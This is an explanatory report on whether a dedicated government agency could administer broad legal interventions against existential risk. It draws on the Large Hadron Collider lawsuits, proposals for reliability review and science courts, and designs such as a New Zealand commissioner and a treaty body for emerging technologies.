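# Whether a dedicated government agency for existential risk would be a workable home for broad legal interventions

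## What are broad legal interventions, and what would they need from an agency?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Governments already regulate several of its possible sources, such as dangerous pathogens and nuclear material, but mostly one industry at a time and to prevent smaller accidents. Over the past two decades, a fairly small group of philosophers, lawyers and risk researchers has argued that the law should deal with extinction as such. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the annual report of the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, urged policymakers to take account of improbable events that could end humanity early. In December 2022, the United States put a definition of existential risk into federal law. Some writers also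 want a dedicated agency whose main statutory task would be to reduce existential or global catastrophic risk. Whether such an agency could work depends a good deal on which laws it would have to administer.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It covers any risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or will lose for good most of its chance to develop in a desirable way. A world regime that seized power and kept it forever could therefore qualify, even though humanity would survive. *Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson 2023), a doctoral thesis in law at City, University of London, limits the term to extinction. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* does the same, defining existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".

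A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity survives it. There is no precise threshold for how severe the harm must be. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković thought that ten million deaths would be enough. Arvidsson adopts a stricter threshold, the death of about a tenth of the world's population (some 800 million people today) or comparable damage. He cites one estimate that the Black Death killed 9.7 per cent of humanity, which would fall just short of a tenth, and another of 11 to 17 per cent, which would exceed it.

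These differences matter when drafting a statute. An agency with power only over extinction risks would have to show, whenever it was challenged, that extinction could follow, which is hard to do for nuclear war. Arvidsson, following the philosopher Toby Ord, reports research suggesting that even a nuclear winter, the cold and darkness after soot from burning cities blocks the sun, would be unlikely to kill everyone. A mandate over global catastrophes avoids this problem but covers much more. The U.S. Code defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" to include threats that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, which might arguably include a long nationwide power cut.

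### Natural hazards, accidents and attacks

Humanity's survival so far is evidence about the risk of extinction from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to estimate how high the yearly risk of natural extinction could have been. If the yearly risk were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been (1 − 1/14,000)^200,000, which is less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the yearly risk were one in 87,000, the chance of surviving would have been about one in ten, so the true risk is likely, but not nearly certain, to be below that level too.

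No such calculation works for human-made hazards. Arvidsson dates the first one relevant to his subject to the atomic bomb, when physicists worried that a single explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Humanity has survived such hazards for less than a century, which is compatible with almost any level of risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 literature review, finds that extinction from outside threats is extremely unlikely, but that the uncertainty about human-made ones is far greater. It remains unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly cause human extinction. The case for regulating human-made hazards therefore rests mainly on the lack of a measured probability. It also rests on the fact that a regulator can order a laboratory to stop work but has no such control over an asteroid. Pandemics fall between the two groups, because a virus may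 arise in nature and then spread through air travel.

Human-made hazards can be further divided into accidents, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory despite its precautions, and attacks, such as a group making and releasing a pathogen on purpose. A permit system directly affects only the people who apply for permits. It can make an escape through a faulty filter less likely, but it helps against terrorists only indirectly, by making legitimate laboratories harder to steal from. Arvidsson leaves attacks out of his proposal for a different reason. He modelled it on the dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where critics feared an accidental catastrophe.

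### Broad and targeted interventions

Arvidsson defines a legal intervention as any legal mechanism, tool or approach meant to make an existential catastrophe less likely. An intervention is targeted if it is aimed at one hazard and broad if it is aimed at two or more.

The targeted proposals he collects include one by a writer named Adams for an international agreement on high-energy physics. Experimenters would raise the energy of particle collisions only gradually, and if they broke the safety rules, the states paying for the project could withdraw their money and obtain an automatic injunction. Another, by Reinmar Nindler, is for a treaty on research into advanced AI. Ord more modestly suggests raising the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million to $80 million, in line with that of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

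The broad proposals vary more. Grant Wilson wants a treaty on emerging technologies, starting with nanotechnology, bioengineering and AI. Catriona McKinnon proposes a new international crime, "postericide", for intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about near-extinction. Others would set up a specialised science court, or amend American environmental law so that judges must grant a preliminary injunction when there is reason to believe human life is at risk. Ord has also raised the idea of a constitution for humanity. Arvidsson treats breadth as a matter of degree. A constitution for humanity reaches further than an amendment to one national statute, though both count as broad.

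Few of these broad interventions need an agency. Prosecutors and criminal courts would handle postericide, and judges would run the science court and grant the injunctions. An agency becomes useful where a law requires somebody to review projects continually, before anything has gone wrong or anybody has sued. Wilson's treaty is an example, because it relies on a body of experts to decide whether there are reasonable grounds for concern about a technology.

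### What an agency is and what it may do

A government agency is a public body that carries out tasks under a statute and has only the powers the law gives it. These may include making rules with legal force, licensing activities so that they cannot start without the agency's approval, inspecting premises, ordering a halt, imposing fines and investigating suspected breaches. An agency may also only be able to advise. Arvidsson describes a draft law by Manfred Kohler that would combine several of these powers. Kohler's "Authority" would authorise certain research and technology projects, demand information, attach conditions, and stop a project temporarily or permanently. It would also keep a public-law register of projects and run a portal where people could report them anonymously.

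Regulation differs from advice in having legal force. *Proportionate and adaptive governance*, from the British standards body BSI, reserves the word "regulation" for legally based instruments that a government authority enforces. A guideline helps firms understand what the regulator expects of them, and a standard records an agreed way of doing something. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) defines a regulator as a person or authority that develops or administers regulation.

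Several other bodies deal with catastrophic risk without regulating anybody. Some assess how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* does this for AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Others coordinate the work of different departments. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from across the government, including the Treasury, NASA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress provided for a committee on global catastrophic risk.

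An accident investigator works backwards from an event to its causes, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board did after the loss of the space shuttle in 2003. Extinction would leave nobody to investigate it, so an investigator in this field could learn only from near misses and smaller disasters.

### One duty, two applicants

A statute could forbid anyone to start a dangerous project before submitting a risk assessment to the agency. Arvidsson sketches such a scheme, in which companies, research institutions and individuals would assess their risks, inform the agency, seek authorisation and enter the project in a database. This duty is a broad intervention because one statute could cover both a virology laboratory that wants to alter a virus and an AI developer that wants to train a new model.

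The drafters would first have to define which projects are dangerous, which is difficult. In 2014, physicists on an experiment called CUORE cooled about 400 kilograms of copper to roughly six thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, a temperature at which no such mass occurs in nature. Apparently nobody had assessed whether this carried an existential risk. Arvidsson suggests that scientists may need to make an assessment whenever they create conditions that do not exist naturally, but he recognizes that this test is too broad, since even a random string of fifty typed characters has probably never existed in this part of the universe. A workable statute therefore needs lists and thresholds, and the agency needs the power to change them as the science develops.

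After that the work for the two applicants diverges, as the following illustration shows.

| Task for the agency | Virology laboratory | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Say who must submit | Lists of pathogens and of alterations to them | Thresholds of computing power or of a model's abilities |
| Obtain the facts | The planned alteration, containment, staff training, waste | Training plans, test results, security of the model's files |
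| Choose the moment | Before the experiment, with a further check if results surprise | Before training, and again before use, since some abilities may appear late |
| Find people who can judge | Virologists, biosafety engineers | Machine-learning researchers, computer-security specialists |
| Check the claims | Visit rooms, count samples, read records | Examine logs and the model itself, perhaps in several countries |
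| Enforce a halt | Stop the work, secure or destroy samples | Stop training, cut off access, account for copies |

The agency could use the same forms, deadlines, register, appeals and penalties for both applicants, but it could share much less of the scientific judgement. An inspector who can spot a badly sealed cabinet has no particular advantage in interpreting a language model's test results. This matters more when the judgement is harder than the administration, as it probably is for rare and novel dangers.

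### Five tests of workability

This report proposes five tests, suggested by the submission duty, for whether an agency could run broad legal interventions. No statute or author sets out these tests, and they don't measure whether the interventions would make extinction less likely.

The agency would first need legal power across hazards. It must be able to compel both the laboratory and the developer, even if one of them belongs to the state or does part of its work abroad. The World Economic Forum observes that regulators can struggle with innovations whose effects lie partly outside their sector or territory. An agency for several hazards would close some of the gaps between sectors, but it would not close those between territories. It would also need the power to act on the documents it receives, because a duty to submit an assessment achieves little if the agency cannot respond to a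 bad one.

The agency would also need information and expertise. An applicant nearly always knows more about its project than the official who reads the file, and at the start even the applicant may not know much. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article mainly about environmental, health and safety risks, discusses this problem as a dilemma of knowledge and control. A developer can change course cheaply early on, before anyone can see the harm, but by the time the harm is visible, people have invested in the technology and customers depend on it. If developers must submit an assessment before starting, the agency has to decide when there is the least evidence, so its staff must be able to notice what the assessment leaves out.

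The third test is whether officials would have a usable decision standard. Kohler's draft would allow a project that carries an existential risk only if it remedies a more likely existential risk. Arvidsson objects that officials would then need two probabilities, when even one is very hard to get. A legislature could instead set a safety goal, which is a numerical limit on the probability of harm. Or it could adopt Arvidsson's reliability review, which checks whether a risk assessment is trustworthy without deciding the underlying science. Under any of these standards, two competent officials with the same file should usually reach the same answer, and the applicant should be able to predict it.

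The fourth need is independence, both from applicants and from ministers who want a project to go ahead. This can conflict with the need for expertise, because the people best able to judge a virology experiment or an AI model have often worked with those who propose it. Bostrom and Ćirković raised the same worry about physicists who vouch for the safety of particle colliders. Kohler's draft would require staff to have no personal stake in the projects they investigate, a rule that deals with shareholdings more easily than with friendships or hopes of a later job.

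Finally, the agency would need to be durable. If it does its work well, no disaster happens, but there would probably be none for a long time under a useless agency either. Its budget and powers would therefore have to survive many years in which it could not point to any disaster it had averted. Even for the modest American reporting duty, the U.S. Code called for the first report within a year of December 2022 and another every ten years thereafter, which puts three presidential elections between the first deadline and the second.

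## Why an agency rather than the courts?

Courts already meet some of the tests for a workable agency. Judges are independent of applicants and ministers, can order a project to stop, and keep their posts through long periods when nothing goes wrong. A legislature that wants a new body therefore has to explain what judges cannot do. Writers on existential risk usually cite the disputes over particle colliders, in which people asked judges to stop projects they feared would destroy the world, and no judge decided whether the danger was real.

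### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, uses the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to collide two beams of particles at enormous speed. Critics feared that the collisions might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. They also feared magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole that might break up ordinary matter, and strangelets, hypothetical lumps of "strange matter" that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. Arvidsson reports that nearly all physicists thought such disasters extremely improbable, and that two safety reviews found no danger.

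An earlier dispute concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which started up in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, law professor Eric Johnson (2016) discusses the risk report that the laboratory commissioned. Under one model, the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was at most one in 10,000, described in the report as a comfortable margin of error. A second version of the report changed the figure to one in 100,000. Johnson contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, which often act when something has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. A one-in-10,000 risk of killing everyone alive amounts to more than 700,000 expected deaths. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, because their figure was an upper bound from one model and they had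 other arguments for ruling out the disaster altogether.

In March 2008 two critics of the Large Hadron Collider sued in federal court in Hawaii. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* identifies them as Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. Neither had a lawyer, according to the court's order in *Sancho v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (2008). They sued the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the American laboratory Fermilab and CERN, and asked for an injunction to keep the collider off until the federal agencies had complied with the National Environmental Policy Act. That law requires an agency to write an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the human environment. An agency that is unsure whether it needs one may first write a shorter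 assessment, which can end in a finding of no significant impact. Sancho and Wagner also wanted four to six months to check CERN's latest safety review for errors.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit that September, while the collider was out of action. After considering federal funding and control of the project, she found the federal role too small to count as a major federal action, so the court had no jurisdiction under the environmental law. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), an advocacy group that filed a brief for physicists who opposed the suit, put the American share of the funds at 10 per cent. The plaintiffs had also invoked the European precautionary principle, a guide to managing risks when the science is uncertain, but Gillmor held that it did not bind the United States. She added that disagreements about the collider belonged in the political process.

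Wagner appealed and lost on different grounds. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. The Ninth Circuit may uphold a dismissal on any ground that the record supports, so the judges did not have to decide whether Gillmor had read the environmental law correctly. Standing requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling would be likely to remedy. Wagner met none of these requirements. He had alleged only possible harm, but the judges required a "credible threat of harm", a phrase quoted in the particle-physics magazine Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). Any danger from the collider did not come from the missing impact statement, and CERN could keep running it whatever an American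 court ordered.

Critics did no better in Europe. A Swiss court reportedly dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity from legal process. The German Constitutional Court held in 2010 that a claimant must at least try to rebut the majority view with scientific arguments, and that the German government had done enough by assessing the risk beforehand. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a delay, and a spokesperson reportedly warned that a decision on the merits could take several years. Arvidsson found no report of any court reaching the merits.

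Even a victory in Hawaii might have changed little, because the environmental law requires an agency to examine a danger but does not forbid it to go ahead. ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), a summary in a law reporter, describes a case in which the law did apply. The Department of Energy had assessed its own plan for a high-containment pathogen laboratory in Livermore, California, including the risk that terrorists might steal and release a pathogen. The Ninth Circuit decided that the department had taken the required "hard look" at the danger and let the assessment stand. A similar ruling on the collider would have left the people who wanted the experiment in charge of judging its safety.

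### What a reviewer would have faced

A judge who heard the case in full would first have struggled with the physics. Marshall Peterson, a lawyer who has written about *Sancho*, suspects that the courts fell back on procedure because they felt incompetent to weigh the theories. In many disputes a judge could wait for further research, but Johnson points out that here only the disputed experiment could supply the missing knowledge. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, American judges can screen expert witnesses without deciding who is right, by asking whether they used a reliable scientific method. Arvidsson explains that this would have failed because only the destruction of the Earth could have confirmed the critics' theory. A strict judge might therefore have excluded the physicists' testimony and had nobody left to explain the case.

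The people who could explain it were not neutral either. Johnson remarks that the experts were afraid either for their livelihoods or for their lives. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote a book on catastrophe, thought that particle physicists had professional and financial reasons to play down the risks. The plaintiffs had declared themselves experts. The physicist Francesco Calogero wanted scientists with no stake in an experiment to assess its dangers, but admitted that those who know most are often the most eager to see the results. Two Nobel prize winners were among the physicists in the Atlantic Legal Foundation's brief. They had come forward partly because they believed the other side had misread their earlier submission as support.

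CERN's website answers the question of whether the collider is dangerous with one word, "No". According to Arvidsson, Johnson followed the wording through three scientific documents and found that the risk went from insignificant to inconceivable to impossible, without anyone giving a numerical probability. Johnson also showed why a number might not have helped. Risk is usually calculated as R = P × L, where P is the probability of the loss and L is its size. If L is infinite and P is zero, Johnson takes the risk to be zero, though a mathematician would call the product undefined. If P is one in a trillion, the risk is infinite and no scientific benefit could justify the experiment. The answer would depend entirely on the difference between zero and one in a trillion, which nobody could measure. Johnson got usable results only after he gave L a finite value.

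### Johnson's case for generalist judges

Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that a judge should assess how likely the physicists were to be wrong rather than try to settle the physics. An American judge may grant a preliminary injunction, which keeps things as they are until trial, if the claimant raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more from a refusal than the defendant would from a delay. The second condition is easily met when the alleged harm is the end of the world. To decide whether there are serious questions, the judge would look for defective theory, mistakes in the scientific work, credulity or neglect among the assessors, and conflicts of interest. A severe enough problem in any one of these areas could justify an injunction. In 2021 Johnson added fraud and faked results to the list.

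Arvidsson collects the objections to Johnson's idea, many of them from a law blog where Johnson first tried it out. One commenter, signing as James Grimmelmann, thought that nobody would be persuaded by a judge who had given up on evaluating the science. John Ellis, a CERN physicist, told *Physics World* that a court has to find the truth and so must ask whether the science is right. Arvidsson replies that the judge would still be looking for the truth, but by a different method. Another commenter observed that a judge would attract a great deal of criticism for stopping the collider and none for leaving it alone. The judge would then have much the same reasons to stay silent as a worried physicist on the project. This objection is hard for Johnson to answer because his own theory rests on the idea that incentives distort judgement.

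Johnson's 2016 article deals with experiments that government agencies run themselves. Sovereign immunity prevents most suits against federal agencies unless Congress has waived it. The Federal Tort Claims Act waives it for negligence, but not for decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and it offers only compensation after the damage, which would not help after an extinction. The Administrative Procedure Act governs how courts review an agency's rules and rulings, but barely covers what an agency does in its own laboratory. Congress passed both laws in 1946, before agencies did science on a large scale. Johnson illustrates the gap with the Brookhaven collider and with NASA's plutonium-powered spacecraft, which critics said could cause millions of cancers if one broke up in the atmosphere. Opponents sued over both and lost. NASA could easily show that it had done the environmental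 paperwork, and the Brookhaven suit failed on procedural grounds.

Johnson argues that an agency should not decide whether its own experiment is safe enough, because it has a stake in its programmes' survival, its scientists may have conflicts of interest, and its managers are as prone to optimism as anyone else. He says courts have the time, resources and independence to reach a fair result. They can make the parties hand over documents, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for weak points. Elsewhere he adds that courts are open to the people affected, which gives them some sense of control over their fate. He accepts that one agency could regulate another's research but says little about it. Arvidsson suspects this is because Johnson expects Congress to do nothing until after a catastrophe, whereas judges could assert a power of review on their own.

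Most of this is an argument against self-regulation. A separate agency that ran no laboratories would have no programme of its own to protect. Johnson does not compare such an agency with the courts in any detail, and he spends only about two of his sixty pages on the positive case for courts. He still has a point about independence, because the head of a separate agency may answer to the same ministers who paid for the experiment, while a judge with a secure post does not.

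### The reliability review, factor by factor

Arvidsson keeps Johnson's four headings but does not tie them to injunctions or judges. Any outside reviewer could use them to ask whether there are reasonable doubts about the work behind a risk assessment. If there are, the project would be delayed. Arvidsson prefers a delay to a ban partly because many legal systems protect freedom of research.

*Defective theory.* A safety argument deserves more confidence the longer its underlying theory has lasted, and less while scientists are still disputing it. Johnson describes how the safety argument about black holes kept changing. In 1999 it was that colliders lacked the energy to make any. Theorists then showed that colliders could make them if space had hidden extra dimensions. The argument became that such black holes would evaporate, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, until a respected theorist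 questioned whether they would. In 2008, just before the Geneva collider started, CERN made a new argument that on some assumptions observations of white dwarf stars ruled out dangerous black holes, and on others the holes would grow too slowly to matter. Johnson says that CERN had abandoned the evaporation argument by then, but according to Larsen's history of the controversy, the 2008 report still relied partly on it. A reviewer with no training in physics could have followed this sequence and found it worrying. Physicists could fairly reply that safety reviews are meant to replace weak arguments with stronger ones.

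*Faulty scientific work.* These are smaller errors in data, calculation or reasoning. Toby Ord and two colleagues have pointed out that an estimate of one in a billion holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the chance of a hidden flaw may be far greater than one in a billion. The collider papers did contain flaws. In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent noted calculation errors in work on Brookhaven, and a year later Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a logical error. The Brookhaven report had relied partly on evidence that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without apparent disaster. But observers can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving planet even if most others had been destroyed. When Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this, they still found the risk "reassuringly small", but by then the collider had been running for five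 years on the basis of the flawed report.

It took specialists to find these errors. A lay reviewer could have asked only whether independent people had checked the work, and for how long. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, raises a different problem by asking whether anyone should sharpen a pencil with a kitchen knife if a possible hidden error is reason enough to stop. Arvidsson answers that nobody has described a way for a pencil to destroy the world, whereas physicists had published papers on strangelets and small black holes. That seems right for colliders, but it helps less with a new technology whose dangers nobody has yet written about.

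Credulity and neglect can lead honest people to misjudge a risk. They may notice evidence that suits them, or work to a tight deadline in an organisation that discourages dissent. Arvidsson's model is the report on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which blamed NASA's culture as much as the physical failure. The evidence about the colliders is thinner, and largely impressions. Calogero thought that many of his colleagues worried too much about how their words would affect public opinion. The astronomer Martin Rees felt that some theorists were trying to reassure people rather than analyse the risk objectively. Neither impression proves that a calculation was wrong. A reviewer with the power to interview staff and read internal messages might learn much more than a reader of published reports.

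*Bias and influence.* Conflicts of interest are easier for an outsider to check than anything else on the list. Brookhaven's director commissioned the assessment of Brookhaven's collider, and Peterson says that CERN employees did much of the safety review of CERN's collider. Calogero suggested that a "blue" team assess the risk objectively, a "red" team argue that the danger is real, and each criticise the other. The red team would need physicists too, and few physicists understand colliders well and have no stake in them. Arvidsson thinks that personal bias matters mostly because it makes errors of theory and calculation more likely.

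An official could therefore have faulted the collider assessments under every heading, but what the official should have done next is much less clear. Arvidsson sets no threshold for how much doubt is reasonable, and because he measures delays against the whole future of humanity, he is willing to consider waiting a century. Ord wrote in 2008 that CERN should take "a decade or five" to think, which could have kept the collider off until 2058. The review gives officials a sensible list of questions, but two officials who agreed on every answer might still disagree about whether to let the project start. It would also be hardest on young fields, where theories are new and nearly all the experts work for the developers.

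### Science courts

Peterson instead proposes a new science court for cases like *Sancho*, equipped to examine the competing scientific claims on their merits. He thinks courts must become the experts as far as they can. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Richard Merrill had warned against this kind of proposal in 1986, because it could burden scientists with the legal system's preoccupation with process and formal argument. Adams, who wants an international agreement on collider experiments, doubts that ordinary courts or science courts could regulate particle physics on their own, and thinks the field most needs a set of rules.

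A science court might have understood Wagner's case better, but he would still have lacked standing and the court would still have had no power over CERN, unless the legislature had changed those rules when it created the court. Arvidsson reports that Grant Wilson, whose proposed treaty relies on a body of experts, concluded from the collider suits that neither domestic nor international courts are equipped for disputes about advanced technologies with a small chance of causing an enormous disaster.

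### Scherer's comparison of courts and agencies

Matthew Scherer's 2016 article on regulating AI offers the fullest comparison in this debate, and Arvidsson uses it to test Johnson's preference for courts. Scherer begins by warning that no institution has a monopoly on any particular competence, and he qualifies nearly every advantage he finds.

Agencies can hire specialists, while most judges are generalists. Expert witnesses can partly make up for this in court, but the parties choose them strategically, and each side can usually find someone qualified. Scherer thinks staff who already know the field are harder to fool than a jury or a generalist judge. But AI research draws on many disciplines and can change direction suddenly, so an official who was an expert when appointed may not be one a few years later.

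An agency can also start its own investigation, whereas a court generally has to rely on what the parties present. This matters less after an accident, because litigation is good at uncovering what a company knew and which safety features it left out. But litigation focuses on the accident, which gives a court a narrow view of the technology. If a machine injures somebody, the trial will deal with the part that failed, and the judge may never hear about the machine's other risks or its benefits. An agency can consider these, and they are often the reason for its work.

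Courts mostly react to harm that has already happened, while agencies can act beforehand. Scherer doubts that agencies often do so, since writing or amending a rule may take too long to keep up with research. Litigation is also slow. The main exception is the interim injunction, which the collider's critics requested but failed to get.

For existential risk, the difference in timing matters most, because a court's skill at assigning blame after an accident is useless if nobody survives. A court's slowness matters less if it can order a halt while the case is pending, but *Sancho* suggests that judges will not do this for a danger they regard as speculative.

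### From any agency to a dedicated one

Arvidsson concludes that oversight by a separate agency is a better starting point than the courts for many existential risks. He presents this as a first impression from a brief comparison, and it needs testing. If such an agency had existed in the United States in 2008, it would not have needed standing, because a regulator can open an investigation without proving that anyone has suffered an injury. It could also have employed physicists. But like the court in Hawaii, it could not have shut down the Large Hadron Collider, which lies under the Swiss-French border. This helps to explain why Arvidsson leans towards an international body.

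Everything in Scherer's comparison applies equally well to a nuclear regulator, a biosafety office or an AI agency, so it doesn't favour an agency for existential risk in particular. His point about expertise may even count against such an agency, because people become specialists by working on one subject and it would cover several.

Arvidsson's own review, by contrast, offers what is probably the best reason in his work for having one agency cover several hazards. Conflicts of interest, rushed deadlines and fast-changing safety arguments look much the same in a virology laboratory as in an AI company, so officials who had learned to spot them in one could use the skill in the other. But if a reviewer can do the job without mastering the science, as Johnson says a judge can, then expertise is no longer a strong reason to prefer an agency to a judge. The agency's remaining advantage is that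 a statute can require developers to come to it before they start, without a worried citizen having to sue.

Courts would still be involved if there were an agency. A developer whose project the agency had stopped would appeal, and a citizen might sue because the agency had approved one. In the Livermore case, the judges accepted the assessment of a department that wanted the laboratory for itself. Courts would have at least as much reason to defer to a regulator with no experiments of its own, so they might well fail to correct its errors.

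## What bodies for existential risk have been proposed?

People who want a standing body for existential risk disagree mainly about how much power it should have. Two New Zealand researchers want a commissioner who would report to Parliament and could only give advice. An American lawyer has proposed a treaty body that would write rules for dangerous technologies, and an American judge has proposed a board that would vet research projects in certain fields. Arvidsson's agency would have the most power, because nobody could start a dangerous project without notifying it and getting its approval. All four are still proposals, and the last three are each no more than a few pages long.

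### A parliamentary commissioner for New Zealand

Boyd and Wilson (2021) asked in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* what kind of public body could manage "extreme risks", their term for global catastrophic and existential risks together. Matt Boyd is a philosopher who runs a research company, and Nick Wilson is a professor of public health.

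Boyd and Wilson wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic, which New Zealand had entered with a plan designed for influenza. Experts had been warning about coronaviruses since SARS, but decision makers had not considered closing the border or running quarantine facilities, the measures the country then relied on. The prime minister's department keeps a national risk register that apparently lists 42 risks, but the public cannot read it. After the Christchurch mosque attacks, the government released part of the terrorism entry, which rated the threat "very high". Boyd and Wilson could not tell what the rating had been before the attacks. The country's 2019 disaster strategy deals mostly with earthquakes, tsunamis and other natural hazards, and does not mention global catastrophic risk.

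From problems like these they derive seven features that the new body should have. It should be:

- anticipatory, so that it looks for dangers that have no precedent;
- central, so that somebody compares all the risks (every department thinks its own are important);
- coordinating, because most measures involve several departments and often several countries;
- apolitical, because short election cycles discourage long projects;
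- transparent, so that outsiders can check its estimates;
- adaptive, because technology changes and institutions tend to defend their existing procedures;
- accountable, so that somebody answers for risks that no single department owns.

Some of these features conflict. A body close to the prime minister can see across the whole government, but it is also the easiest to use for political ends. Transparency can also conflict with security. Boyd and Wilson accept that a government may need to black out sensitive parts of its risk register, yet they want public, "unredacted" reports on catastrophic risks over fifty years or more. For engineered pathogens, such a report could help an attacker.

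The body would search for neglected risks, hire independent experts to look for weaknesses in existing plans, test emergency arrangements against disasters worse than any in the past, and scrutinize irreversible government decisions. It would also rank risks by how much expected harm the country could avoid each year by acting. For example, if a disaster had a yearly probability of one in a thousand and would kill five million people, the expected loss would be 5,000 lives a year, and a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save 500. This method works well for hazards with a known frequency, but officials would have to guess the yearly probability of human-made hazards.

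Boyd and Wilson then compare eight possible homes for these tasks. They judge whether each has the seven features and list a few of its advantages and disadvantages, but they give no scores.

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists, sits close to the top, sees across all ministries | Secretive, open to political use, needs a longer view |
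| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Independent, and a statute could build in all seven features | Outside the core of government, which could ignore the advice |
| Select committee of members of Parliament | Lasting part of Parliament, can run inquiries | Political by nature, tied to elections, poor record of using experts |
| Commission, like the existing Climate Change Commission | Independent advice, clear responsibility for giving it | Not central enough, perhaps not accountable, easy to ignore |
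| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialists could serve every ministry | Not central enough, and the work may end with the adviser's term |
| Ministry for the Future | Could gather the most expertise in one place | Depends on its minister, works badly across departments |
| Wider mandate for the Auditor-General | Already exists, apolitical, reports to Parliament | Risk would be one task among many, and the focus on auditing may get in the way |
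| Futures advisers in every department | Expertise stays where the work is | Nobody compares the risks, and familiar issues may crowd out new ones |

Some of the objections come from experience. The chief science adviser's office published a series on risk, but the series stopped when Peter Gluckman's term ended and the government changed. Gluckman later preferred the Auditor-General, in a report with Anne Bardsley.

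Boyd and Wilson favour the commissioner, working with a select committee. The law would guarantee the office's funding and set dates for its reports. Every head of a government department must now publish a briefing on long-term issues every three years, independently of ministers, and the commissioner could help with the parts on risk. Boyd and Wilson want a leader chosen for an understanding of extreme risks, but do not say who should choose. Their model is the parliamentary commissioner for the environment, whom the Governor-General appoints on the recommendation of the House of Representatives.

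Boyd and Wilson treat the commissioner more leniently than the alternatives. They judge most of the alternatives by how real institutions have behaved, but the commissioner by what a good statute could make it. A commission would have nearly the same strengths and the same main weakness, that ministers could ignore it, yet they mark only the commission down as insufficiently central. They also concede that other structures could work if designed around the seven features. Their study does establish that adding the job to an existing office has specific drawbacks, which anyone who prefers that route would have to address.

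Their survey of other countries gives some support to a body that deals only with extreme risks, because officials who are responsible for the future in general seem to spend their time on subjects that voters already care about. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, with statutory powers to represent people not yet born. The commissioner's 2020 report concentrates on the environment, jobs, transport and wellbeing. It uses the word "catastrophic" only for climate change and mass extinction, and never uses "existential". Finland's parliament has a 17-member Committee for the Future, and a 2018 government report from the same system was about the future of work. Sweden's Council on the Future also had a working group on jobs.

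The commissioner could not administer the submission duty described earlier, which requires a virology laboratory or an AI developer to submit a risk assessment before starting work. Parliament could order developers to send their assessments to the office, and the commissioner could publish a worrying one. But nobody would have to wait for a reply before starting, and Boyd and Wilson do not propose giving the commissioner the power to stop any work.

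### A treaty body that makes rules

Grant Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, proposed something much stronger, a treaty that would start with bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. States could add other technologies later without negotiating a new treaty. Wilson, who is not the New Zealand professor, worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation. He thought at the time that only bioengineering posed an immediate danger, but he wanted one treaty for all three technologies because he expected them to merge. One of his examples is a weapon that carries an engineered organism in a nanoparticle and releases it when it detects certain genes in a person's DNA.

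A "body of experts" would run the system. Its members would be scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society, chosen for their expertise and for balance among world regions. Part of the civil society members' role would be to tell the others how much risk the public is willing to accept.

A version of the precautionary principle would start a review. Wilson finds most versions in existing treaties too weak. Under the UN climate convention, for instance, states should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but that does not oblige them to do anything. He prefers the approach of the treaty on trade in endangered species, whose members must act in the interest of a species when they are unsure. In his proposed treaty, the experts would ask whether the available data show "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk is above the acceptable level.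 If so, every member state would have to regulate the technology, or even ban it until there is more research. Its developers would then have to rebut the concern. His example is a swarm of tiny robots that search for oil underground.

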